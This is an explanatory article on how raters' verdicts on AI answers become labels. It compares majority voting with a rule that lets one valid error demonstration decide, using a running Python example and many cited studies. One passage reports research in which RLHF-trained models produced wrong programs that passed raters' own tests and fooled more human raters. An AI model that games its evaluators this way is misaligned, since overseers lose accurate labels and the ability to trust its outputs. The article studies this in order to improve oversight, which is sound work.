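# False error demonstrations by raters, and how a single-objection rule can guard against them

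## What is an error demonstration, and why let one decide a label?

Developers of AI language models rely on raters, who are people and increasingly other AI models, to judge whether a model's answers are correct. The verdict recorded for an answer is its label, and developers use labels both to evaluate models and to train them. Raters can overlook flaws, as when a program reads well and runs without crashing but gives a wrong result in a case nobody thought to try. A flawed answer labeled "correct" is a missed error, and a correct answer labeled "wrong" is a false rejection.

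An objection is a rater's claim that an answer contains an error, and an error demonstration is the evidence the rater offers for it. This could be a test that a program fails, a counterexample, the step at which a proof breaks, or a source that contradicts a stated fact. In some schemes, one rater who can demonstrate an error overrules any number of raters who saw none. Demonstrations can themselves be wrong, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on how badly majority voting, the usual alternative, performs.

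### How ratings become labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models, people first rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct outputs, which only untimed experts could judge reliably, but the reward model learns to imitate the opinions of individuals in a hurry. If raters regularly overlook some kind of flaw, training does not discourage it.

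When several raters judge the same item, someone has to combine their verdicts into one label, usually by majority vote or by having another person settle disagreements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some evidence for voting. Each text had three human coders, and AI annotators generally agreed better with the label that at least two coders had chosen than with individual coders. This suggests that part of the disagreement was individual noise and that voting reduced it. But voting preserves a mistake that most raters share. Most of the managers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) tried to reach high agreement between raters, and four of them also said that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct.

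### Why a majority can miss an error

Take a small programming task: given a list of integers with at least two distinct values, return the second-largest distinct value. Answer A is one line of Python:

```python
sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

It discards duplicates, sorts what is left in ascending order and takes the second item from the end, which is correct for every list the task allows. Answer B removes one copy of the maximum and returns the maximum of the rest:

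```python
ys = list(xs)
ys.remove(max(ys))
return max(ys)
```

Answer B is correct whenever the largest value occurs once. If the largest value occurs twice or more, a copy remains after the removal, and B returns it. Suppose three raters examine B. The first tries [4, 1, 9] and gets 4. The second is more careful and includes a duplicate, but [4, 4, 9] also gives 4. Both approve. The third tries [3, 7, 7], gets 7 where the answer should be 3, and objects. By majority vote, B is labeled correct.

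A majority vote tends to miss any flaw that each rater is more likely to overlook than notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the theory of majority voting to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the right verdict less likely. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a majority of three notices it about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16%, both worse than one rater working alone.

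Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, studied when people fall below that line. They gave each of 296 online participants one of two kinds of puzzle, then asked them to accept or reject a correct solution, a wrong one and their own. One puzzle was to find a closed route through a network that visits every point once, and a proposed route is easy to check. The other was to find a winning move in a strategy game, where checking a move means working through the possible replies. The hard versions were about equally difficult, and fewer than one in five participants solved either. Among those who failed, 94% rejected a wrong route, but only 45% rejected a wrong move. In the same group, 88% accepted a correct route, but only 36% accepted a correct move.

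The same paper also derives when adding members starts to do harm. Let s be the share of members who can solve the problem, and assume that these members always judge solutions correctly. For majority votes to keep improving as the group grows, the other members must judge correctly with a probability above (0.5 − s)/(1 − s), which is roughly 39% when s is 18%. In simulations built on the participants' actual results, majorities judging the strategy game did best with 12 members and got worse beyond that. The participants never talked to one another and nobody had to show why a solution was wrong, so the study measures the effect of voting alone.

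The best-known measurement for AI output judged by people is by Wen and colleagues. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs that a small language model had written for competition-style problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. In a pilot study, raters had written 2.4 tests per program on average, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings. The researchers therefore trained the model on a stand-in for human approval, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark's collection.

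Before this training, raters approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. After it, they approved 47.9%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas some from the trained model passed every test the rater tried. One of these passed four tests in a row and completely convinced its rater, but passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. In a second experiment, 35 raters had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another.

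The evidence for the increases is weaker than the evidence that raters are fallible. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the set-up had cut off the ends of about a third of the programming prompts. It had also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. On the question-answering task, most of the shortened stories no longer contained the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups and also moved to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They did not retrain on the programming task or repeat any of the human studies. The 47.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does to a model, but it still shows how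 often competent people with a test runner missed errors in one batch of wrong programs. Even the 29.6% from before the disputed training stage is a high rate of missed errors.

These percentages are averages over single judgements, not results of votes, and they don't show how much raters' accuracy varies between programs. Almost everyone will object to a program that crashes at once, but nearly every rater may miss a flaw that needs an unusual input. A majority vote fails on the second kind of program even if the average rater does quite well overall.

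Raters also tend to miss the same things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, and that the combined verdicts of crowds do too, although crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals. Raters will probably miss flaws more often as models improve and flawed answers become rarer.

The problem is worse with AI raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote among all 14 caught 19.2%. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding more AI judges does not generally solve this, because their errors are not independent.

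### Letting one objection decide

Under the single-objection rule, one accepted objection marks an answer as wrong, however many raters approved it. Answer B therefore fails despite its two approvals. If five raters each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, and they err independently, at least one notices it 83% of the time, while a majority notices it 16% of the time.

Closely related rules are already in use. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had an AI model check the same mathematical proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported an error. Detection improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting over the same checks made almost no difference. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adopts the same rule and explains the tradeoff. Another check can add an objection but can't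 withdraw one, so missed errors fall and false rejections rise.

OpenAI applied a version of the single-objection rule with human raters. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from a benchmark of real software repairs, looking for unclear instructions and unfair tests. Three developers judged each task, and the most severe verdict counted because problems are easy to miss. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI accepted that the filter probably removed too many, and a later audit, in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, still found faults in tasks that had passed. The developers were judging benchmark tasks, not answers, and did not have to demonstrate the problems they reported. Losing good tasks also harms a benchmark less than wrong labels harm training data, because training pushes the model away from a correct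 answer that is labelled wrong.

That drawback is the main reason to require a demonstration and not just an objection. An objection alone is only as reliable as the rater who makes it, and raters vary greatly. Someone who sees only the word "wrong" can't tell a sound objection from nonsense. Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand a sample of cases in which an AI checker had rejected a proof that human annotators had marked as correct. Of 20 such objections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the annotators had missed, and two were nonsense. Of 20 by a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense.

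A rater who calls Answer B correct is making a claim about every list the task allows, but has tried only a handful. One list on which the answer fails is enough to prove it wrong. Ten approvals are therefore compatible with one real counterexample, because the ten raters never tried that list. The counterexample [3, 7, 7] is also far easier to check than to find. A reader who would never have thought of it can work through it in seconds, without trusting the person who found it.

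Psychologists call a similar effect in group problem-solving "truth wins": on problems whose answers can be proved right or wrong, a lone member with the right answer usually persuades the group. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether the argument itself is what persuades people. They gave 42 students short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, then showed them a printed argument that an earlier participant had made for a different answer. Students who had been wrong and read a correct argument switched in 45% of cases. No student who had been right switched to the wrong answer. This suggests that people can tell good arguments from bad, at least on puzzles this small. But more than half the time, a correct argument failed to persuade a student who had been wrong. If a demonstration had to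 persuade a majority before it counted, many good ones would fail, so it is better to check whether a demonstration is valid than how many people it persuades.

### What a valid demonstration has to establish

The test used here for validity is a working definition and does not come from the literature. It has four conditions:

1. The case lies within the task.
2. The answer really behaves as the rater says it does.
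3. The specification, meaning what the task requires, calls for something else.
4. The difference matters to the label.

The objection to Answer B meets all four. The list [3, 7, 7] contains integers and has two distinct values, so the task allows it. Removing one 7 leaves [3, 7], whose maximum is 7, so B returns 7, which anyone can confirm by running the code. The distinct values are 3 and 7, so the specification requires 3. The label records whether the program returns the right value, so one wrong value on a permitted input is enough to make B wrong.

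Each condition needs its own check, because a demonstration can satisfy three of them and still prove nothing. Wen and colleagues saw the first condition fail during training, when they dropped raters for carelessness such as writing tests in the wrong input format and then declaring the program wrong. The program may well have failed those tests, but the task didn't require it to handle them. The third condition can fail when a rater misreads the task. A rater who overlooked the word "distinct" could offer the same list, [3, 7, 7], against Answer A, expecting 7 and getting the correct 3. The fourth condition depends partly on the grading standard. In the review by Huang and colleagues, nine of GPT-5's 20 objections concerned typos or slips that are easy to repair, and the standard determines whether such a slip makes a proof "wrong".

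## In what ways can a demonstration be wrong?

Answer A, the one-line program from the example above, returns the second-largest distinct value of every list the task allows. Any demonstration of an error in it is therefore false and must fail at least one of the four conditions for validity, which makes A useful for sorting the ways a demonstration can fail.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a formal account of what a counterexample must do. In their account a claim consists of a set of conditions, H, and a proposition, P. It asserts that whatever meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

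H(x) ⟹ P(x)

A counterexample is some x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. If H(x\*) is false, the claim doesn't apply to x\*, so x\* can't refute it. For a programming task, H means that the input obeys the format and limits in the problem statement, and P means that the program solves the problem for that input. Sinha and colleagues built a benchmark called REFUTE on this definition. It contains 324 wrong programs that people submitted to online programming contests, and language models have to find an input that makes each one fail. A script checks that the input obeys the rules, and the researchers compare the program's output with that of a trusted solution.

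H is the condition that the case lies within the task. Showing that P is false also requires that the program actually returns what the rater reports and that the specification calls for something else. The formula doesn't include whether the difference matters, because under contest rules a single wrong output fails the program.

### The case lies outside the task

Suppose a rater runs A on [5, 5] and it crashes. Discarding duplicates leaves only one value, so there is no second-to-last item to take. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but the task guarantees at least two distinct values, so a correct answer doesn't have to handle this list.

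The same thing happens in mathematics. A rater might object to the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd by pointing out that 2 is an even prime. That is true, but the theorem doesn't cover 2. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to make practice problems for language models. It starts from a proved theorem with two hypotheses and a conclusion, deletes one hypothesis, and asks for an object that meets the remaining hypothesis but breaks the conclusion. Any such object must violate the deleted hypothesis, since otherwise the theorem would force the conclusion to hold. If the deleted hypothesis is "greater than 2", the number 2 is a valid answer because it refutes "every prime is odd", though it doesn't refute the original theorem.

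Such demonstrations can be persuasive partly because they are often real counterexamples to a broader claim that nobody made. For example, the list [5, 5] refutes the claim that A works on every list of integers.

When a rater disputes a factual answer, the rater's evidence may be for a different date than the answer. Suppose an answer says a town had 48,000 people in 2021, and a rater cites a census table that gives 45,200. If the table is from 2011, both figures can be right.

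An input doesn't always show whether it falls within the limits of a task. The C and C++ standards leave the behavior of some programs undefined, so a compiler may produce any output for them. Such a program can look like an ordinary compiler test, but its output can't show that the compiler is wrong. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written tests for ten large programs, two of them compilers. One test of the Clang compiler had to use only memory alignments that are powers of two, because Clang's manual leaves the result undefined for other alignments.

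If nobody has written down which inputs a program must handle, a failing input can count as either a real error or a false demonstration. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool that tests whether a program has a stated property by running it on many random inputs. Claessen and Hughes used it to compare two programs that look for contradictions in sets of logical clauses, and found three bugs. All three came from unstated assumptions about the input, such as that no clause contains the same term twice. Claessen and Hughes reasonably blamed the programs. If the specification had ruled out those inputs, the same failures would have been false demonstrations.

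Disallowed inputs also appear in published test collections. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, checked the tests for 2,000 contest problems and found that only 71% of the tests in one collection, CodeContests, obeyed their problem's rules. CodeContests includes many tests made by altering existing ones, and an alteration can easily break a rule that the original obeyed.

### The answer did not do what the rater reports

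A rater usually runs a program through a harness, the code that feeds it inputs and collects its outputs. Suppose a harness reads the list [3, 10, 9] from a file and passes the numbers to A as text. Text sorts character by character, so the sorted order is "10", "3", "9". The second item from the end is now "3", and the rater reports that A returned 3 when the right answer is 9.

The task allows the list [3, 10, 9], and 9 is the right answer, but A never received that list. A reviewer who repeats the test with the same harness will see the same wrong result, so reproducing a failure is only useful if the second run doesn't share the first one's faults.

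Professional test code has plenty of these faults. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code* (Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah, 2015) classified 443 reports of faulty tests that developers had fixed in open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. In 97% of them, the test had failed although the software was correct. The figure is this high partly because a test that wrongly passes draws no attention. Among the false alarms, 21% came from tests that fail only some of the time, for instance because they don't wait for a slow operation to finish. Another 18% came from differences between operating systems or software versions, and 14% from mishandled resources, such as one test leaving behind something that interferes with the next. These three causes account for more than half of the false alarms, and in most of these cases the fault lay in how the test ran rather than in what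 it expected.

A rater can misreport a written answer, even though checking it needs no harness. For example, the rater may quote a sentence without its qualification or criticize a step that isn't in the proof.

### The expected result is wrong

The list [3, 7, 7] is a sound counterexample to Answer B, but it is a false demonstration against Answer A if the rater has overlooked the word "distinct" and expects 7. A demonstration therefore needs both an input and a claim about the right result, and that claim can be wrong even when the input is well chosen.

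Raters can also understand the task and still work out the wrong result. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write five tests for each of 142 programming tasks from the task description alone. They measured its choice of inputs separately from its expected results. Of the tests requested, 28.6% had both an allowed input and the right expected result. They then tried the inputs on a collection of wrong programs. With the right expected results, the inputs would have exposed 24.1% of these programs. The tests that actually had the right expected results exposed 12.2%, so the model missed about half of the wrong programs it could have exposed because its expected results were wrong. Training raised the share of correct tests to 42.5%, but the share of wrong programs exposed rose only to 14.2%.

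The inputs most worth trying are often those whose correct result is hardest to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) reports that language models trying to break a particular faulty program found more inputs that did so than models writing tests without that aim, but they also gave the wrong expected result more often. When Liang and colleagues rewarded their model for correct tests and gave no credit for exposing wrong programs, 47.0% of its tests were correct, but its inputs could have exposed only 21.6% of the wrong programs, less than before training. A rater who sticks to easy cases will likewise make few false demonstrations but find few subtle errors.

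One way to avoid working out each result by hand is to write a second program and compare its outputs with those of the first. Claessen and Hughes suggest an older version of the program or a simpler, slower one that is "obviously correct". Sinha and colleagues tested how well this works when a language model writes the slow version. Each model wrote a generator of random inputs and a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility. A computer then ran the brute-force solution and the program being checked until an input made their outputs differ, and that input became the model's counterexample.

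Averaged over four models, 35% of all samples ended in an incorrect counterexample. Of these, 14% broke the input rules and the other 86% came from the model's own faulty brute-force solution. The models found a real counterexample for only about 5% of the programs on average, so they produced roughly seven false demonstrations for every sound one.

The search stops at the first disagreement, whichever program is at fault, and this is why a faulty reference does so much damage. A rater who overlooks "distinct" might write this as the obviously correct version:

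```python
sorted(xs)[-2]
```

It returns 7 for [3, 7, 7]. It returns the same value as Answer B for every list, because removing one copy of the maximum and taking the maximum of the rest also gives the second item from the top. A random search would soon find a list with a repeated maximum, and the rater would conclude that A is wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that many of their searches ended quickly for reasons like this. When they let the models compare against the trusted solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

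Every program in REFUTE is wrong, so the 35% is not a false-rejection rate. A false demonstration there leads to the right label for a bad reason. Shi and colleagues found a few such cases in another test collection. After they removed the disallowed inputs, the share of wrong programs that the tests caught fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, so a few programs had been failing only on inputs they never had to handle. The effect was tiny, but it means that a correct label does not prove the demonstration was sound. If the same faulty brute-force solutions were used against correct programs, every disagreement they produced would be a false demonstration, and accepting it would cause a false rejection. Sinha and colleagues did not test that.

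The models tested on REFUTE also date from early 2025, when the best, o3-mini, broke fewer than one in ten of the programs by any of the methods tried. Newer models did far better in tests by Shi and colleagues, where DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its target programs and GPT-5-Mini 51.4%. Those tests used different programs and also counted running too slowly or using too much memory as failure, so the figures don't measure progress on REFUTE. A more important difference is that the model proposes only the input, and a verified solution supplies the expected result. Expert competitive programmers checked 600 of the resulting tests and found all of them valid.

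This is good evidence that, where a trusted solution exists, the expected result should come from that solution rather than from the rater. But people often need raters because they have no trusted solution.

Sometimes the rater's expectation comes from an assumption about what a program is for. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 examine 100 Python packages, write tests for what the code appeared to promise, and report the failures it judged to be bugs. One test required Easter to fall on a Sunday. A date library failed it in various years when asked for Easter in the older Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems, though they admitted it was confusing. The researchers had picked this report as one of five to send to developers, so careful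 human readers had believed it too. In another case, the agent expected a component called LookupDict to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and because it was built on one. Its maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

A result can also differ from the expected one without being wrong. If a task asks for any two numbers in [1, 9, 4, 6] that add up to 10, 1 and 9 are correct, and so are 4 and 6. A rater who has only one of these pairs in mind may reject the other. Sinha and colleagues and Liang and colleagues left out problems that allow several correct outputs, so their figures exclude this kind of mistake.

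### The difference does not matter to the label

Answer A sorts all the distinct values, although a single pass through the list is enough to find the second-largest. A rater who complains that A is slower than necessary is right, but the complaint doesn't make A wrong if the task sets no time limit.

The same measurement could be a sound demonstration if there were a time limit. Shi and colleagues counted a program as broken if it exceeded the limits on time or memory, because contest problems set such limits. Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose programs that had given wrong answers and left out those that had only been too slow. Neither choice is a mistake, but the label's meaning must be stated before anyone can say whether a defect counts against it.

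Maaz and colleagues found many complaints that were true but minor. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the agent's reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but they would report only 32% to the maintainers. Nearly a quarter of the reports were therefore correct but, in the reviewers' opinion, not worth a developer's time. The two reviewers agreed rather poorly before they discussed their verdicts.

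### How the failures divide

Claessen and Hughes reported that the errors they found with QuickCheck were divided roughly evenly between the program, the specification and the generator of test inputs, so about two-thirds were in the test rather than the program. Errors in the specification led to wrong expectations, and errors in the generator could produce inputs that the program didn't have to handle. This was an informal remark about their own use of the tool, not based on a count.

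In one case study, Claessen and Hughes tested a program for unification, which looks for substitutions that make two expressions identical. They found no errors in the program, but they did find errors in their own specification. They had written down what looked like an obvious law: once a substitution has been applied repeatedly until nothing is left to replace, applying it again changes nothing. QuickCheck refuted the law, which fails for substitutions that refer back to themselves in a circle, so they had to add the missing condition.

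That case could be classified either as a circular substitution that lay outside the task or as a requirement that the rater stated wrongly. The choice depends on where the specification puts its conditions, so counts by category are only approximate.

More recently, Naziri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran the agent that Maaz and colleagues had designed, now with Claude Opus 5. They examined a random sample of 30 distinct failures from its finished tests, and two of the researchers judged that nine were real faults in the software. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, four of 30 were real. The samples are small, and the agent's share of real faults could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but most of the failing tests in both samples were probably false demonstrations. It matters that the software was mature and widely used, because when an answer has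 few real faults left, a larger share of the objections to it will be false, even if raters are as careful as before.

Checking made a large difference. In a separate search for bugs, an AI model first discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 reports they sent, developers had confirmed 109, rejected three, and not yet ruled on the other 68. Nobody reviewed the failures that the AI model had discarded, so the number of real bugs among them is unknown. A check used with a single-objection rule has to keep sound objections as well as reject false ones, because otherwise it can overrule a lone rater who is right.

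### What a program can detect

A disallowed input is the easiest of these failures to catch automatically. An input validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules, would reject [5, 5] if the rules were coded correctly. A program can also rerun the answer in a clean environment, several times if necessary, which would expose the harness that turned numbers into text.

Mathematics allows a stricter check if someone translates the claim into a formal language. Li and colleagues use Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, to confirm that some object meets the hypotheses but violates the conclusion. They point out that the proof may still rely on a different object from the one the model proposed. Lean also checks only the formal statement, so a person still has to compare that statement with the original claim. A translation that drops "greater than 2", for example,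 would make the number 2 a valid counterexample to the formal statement.

Wrong expected results are harder for a program to catch unless it has a reference solution that there is good reason to trust. Without one, any program that computes the expected result depends on somebody's reading of the task, and if the rater wrote the program, that reading is the one in dispute. Unclear tasks make this worse because two careful readers may expect different results. Whether a true defect matters depends on the grading standard, and judging whether a source is reliable also usually takes a person, though a program could at least flag a table from the wrong year.

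The misreading of "distinct" would pass every automatic check that doesn't include a trusted solution. The validator accepts [3, 7, 7], and a clean rerun confirms that A returns 3 rather than the 7 the rater expected. A reviewer has to reread the task to see that the objection is false.

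## How often do people's claimed errors fail to be confirmed?

The share of claimed errors that are confirmed ranges from under half to about 99%, depending on the task and who is judging. None of these figures comes from a trial of the single-objection rule. Most come from researchers building datasets, who asked some people to find errors in a model's output and others to check those errors, so that the researchers could discard doubtful examples.

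### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid writers to fool a language model at natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. Each writer received a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither), then wrote a statement that fit the label given the passage. If the model chose a different label, this counted as a claimed error, and the writer explained why the model might have gone wrong.

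One passage, for example, described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer had to produce a "definitely incorrect" statement, and wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model labeled it definitely correct. Two other people then judged the statement, with a third to break ties, and an error counted as confirmed if at least two of them agreed with the writer's label. Here two agreed and one chose "neither", so the error was confirmed.

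The writer couldn't misreport what the model had answered, because the computer recorded it. What the verifiers checked was the expected result.

The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first two used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction and other kinds of text.

| Round | Claimed errors | Confirmed errors | Unconfirmed claims | Share of claims confirmed |
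|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 11.35% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 8.52% | 49% |
| 3, all passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 8.87% | 49% |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.87% | 47% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of all examples in a round. The last is the confirmed rate divided by the claimed rate. From the second round on, about half of the claimed errors were not confirmed, although the writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error.

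### What an unconfirmed claim means

The other half can't be assumed to be false demonstrations, because a verifier can also be wrong, or can disagree about a statement that reasonable people read differently. *Adversarial NLI* asks people to separate "definitely incorrect" from "neither", and the distinction is often unclear. In a similar project, *Models in the Loop* (2021), crowdworkers checked questions written by other workers, many of which were written to fool a question-answering model. The checkers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

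A demonstration can be false even when the answer is wrong, as with the faulty programs in REFUTE. Suppose the writer's label is "definitely incorrect", the model answers "definitely correct", and both verifiers choose "neither". Then both the writer's expected result and the model's answer were wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a few such cases among 46 reviewed items on which a model had disagreed with the human label. Most of the 46 disagreements were due to the model's mistake, but many were due to the human's.

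Verifiers sometimes confirm false claims, so the share of false demonstrations can be higher than the share of claims that go unconfirmed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review error marks that someone else had made on machine translations. In one document per language pair, the researchers planted fake marks on random words that three earlier raters had left alone. The reviewers kept 12.8% of the fakes unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few careless reviewers account for much of this. One kept 78.8%, while the median reviewer kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German. A wrong objection with a plausible explanation might be confirmed more often than these random marks, which came with no argument in their favor.

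A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let F be the share of claims that are false, t the probability that verifiers confirm a sound claim, and f the probability that they confirm a false one. The share of claims confirmed, c, is then

c = t(1 − F) + fF, which gives F = (t − c) / (t − f).

With perfect verifiers (t = 1, f = 0) and c = 49%, as in the second round, 51% of the claims are false. If verifiers reject a fifth of the sound claims but never accept a false one, the figure drops to 39%. If they accept every sound claim but also a fifth of the false ones, it rises to 64%. If they make both kinds of mistake at that rate, the errors nearly cancel and the figure is 52%. Nobody measured t or f for these verifiers, so the data support little more than an estimate of roughly half, with a wide margin of error.

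### Questions about pictures

The confirmed share was much higher in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the AdVQA dataset. Workers asked a model questions about a photograph until it gave an answer they considered wrong. They claimed an error on 33,074 of 75,669 questions (43.71%), and validation upheld 28,522 of those claims (86%).

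Two new workers saw the picture, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct and whether the question was valid. A question was valid if the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it doesn't need a picture. A third worker settled disagreements. A claimed error could therefore go unconfirmed either because the model was right or because the question was invalid, and the published totals don't separate the two.

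Some invalid questions probably passed validation. Ten more people answered each validated question and could mark it "unanswerable". "Unanswerable" was the most common answer to questions that didn't call for a yes, a no or a number, but a program that always gave it would have scored only about 9% on those questions.

One likely reason these objectors were confirmed so much more often than the writers in *Adversarial NLI* is that there were more real errors to find. The picture model was actually wrong on more than a third of the questions, compared with less than a tenth of the examples in the later language rounds. The judgment was probably easier as well. Anyone who can see that a television is an LG knows that "Samsung" is wrong, and the worker objected only after seeing the answer. The writers in *Adversarial NLI* had to write a statement to fit a label before the model answered, so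 a statement that fit poorly could count as a claimed error even if nobody had spotted a mistake.

### Newer checks on human objections

Riley and colleagues also measured how often raters deleted or changed real error marks when reviewing them. The raters were professional translators who do this work regularly, and they didn't know who had made the marks. They deleted 25.3% of a colleague's marks in Chinese–English and 20.9% in English–German, and changed roughly another 12% in each language pair, for example by altering the severity.

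Not all of those deletions reflect a mistake by the first rater. When translators reviewed their own earlier marks, they deleted 10–11% of them, so some of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent from one day to the next. The second translator also marked new errors, more than half as many as the first had marked. In this work, overlooked errors were a bigger problem than wrongly claimed ones, which is some support for taking a lone objector seriously.

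Less specialized raters can do far worse. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) includes a recheck of 108 error marks that crowdworkers had made in model-written text. Only 45.3% of the marks were correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification task. The sample is small, and the researchers did the recheck themselves.

Experts disagree as well. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), specialists went through AI-written arguments sentence by sentence, flagged whatever was illogical, untrue or misleading, and explained the problem. Two reviewers checked each argument about surgery, and two others checked each argument about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Based on the published counts, when one surgery reviewer flagged a sentence, the other also flagged it about 71% of the time, compared with about 88% for Lojban. With few exceptions, the reviewers worked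 independently, so an unmatched flag usually doesn't mean that the second reviewer read the first one's explanation and rejected it. Some of the unmatched flags were surely real errors that the other reviewer overlooked.

People can also agree that something is wrong but disagree about what it is. In another task, a human expert matched the reference verdict on an argument about a program 92% of the time, but the expert's description of the flaw matched the reference description only 60% of the time, according to an AI model that compared the two.

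The programming part of *FindTheFlaws* is the closest to the scheme discussed here, because a programmer who rejected a program had to supply a test that it failed. The researchers used 650 contest problems, half paired with a correct program and half with a program in which GPT-4 had inserted a subtle bug. They kept only bugs that the benchmark's own tests exposed and that GPT-4 missed when asked to look for them. Two programmers judged each program. Approving a program took more work than rejecting it, because approval required four tests that the program passed.

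The published rates for the human baseline work out to three false rejections among 316 correct programs and seven missed errors among 317 flawed ones. So 310 of 313 rejections, or 99%, were right. This is an encouraging result, but there are several reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- The figures score the programmers' verdicts and not their tests, so some of the correct rejections may rest on bad tests.
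- The researchers excluded seven problems because an annotator had found a serious fault or ambiguity in the problem itself, and unclear problems are where false demonstrations are most likely.
- Half the programs were flawed. If only one in a hundred had been, the same error rates would have made about half of all rejections false.

The programmers also missed far fewer errors than the students tested by Wen and colleagues. The bugs, the raters or the working conditions must have differed a lot, and it's hard to know which result is closer to ordinary rating work.

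Recchia and colleagues also rechecked 198 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions. Their 20 experts, 17 of whom had PhDs, read step-by-step solutions based on the question writers' explanations. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt, so the experts may well have been right. The questions came from the benchmark's high-quality subset, where disputes should be rarer than usual. The count also includes only disputes that remained after the experts read the explanation, so it doesn't show how many people first objected and then changed their minds.

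### People, models and the two together

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared people's objections to code with those of AI models. The people were contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes over each critique. The models were ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. Other contractors rated each critique without knowing who had written it. They recorded, among other things, whether the critique contained an invented problem or a "nitpick", a trivial complaint.

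People's critiques contained invented problems and nitpicks least often. CriticGPT's contained them much more often than people's, but substantially less often than ChatGPT's. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, fell between people alone and CriticGPT alone. They often removed comments, but evidently not all the bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after seeing problems that the model had invented.

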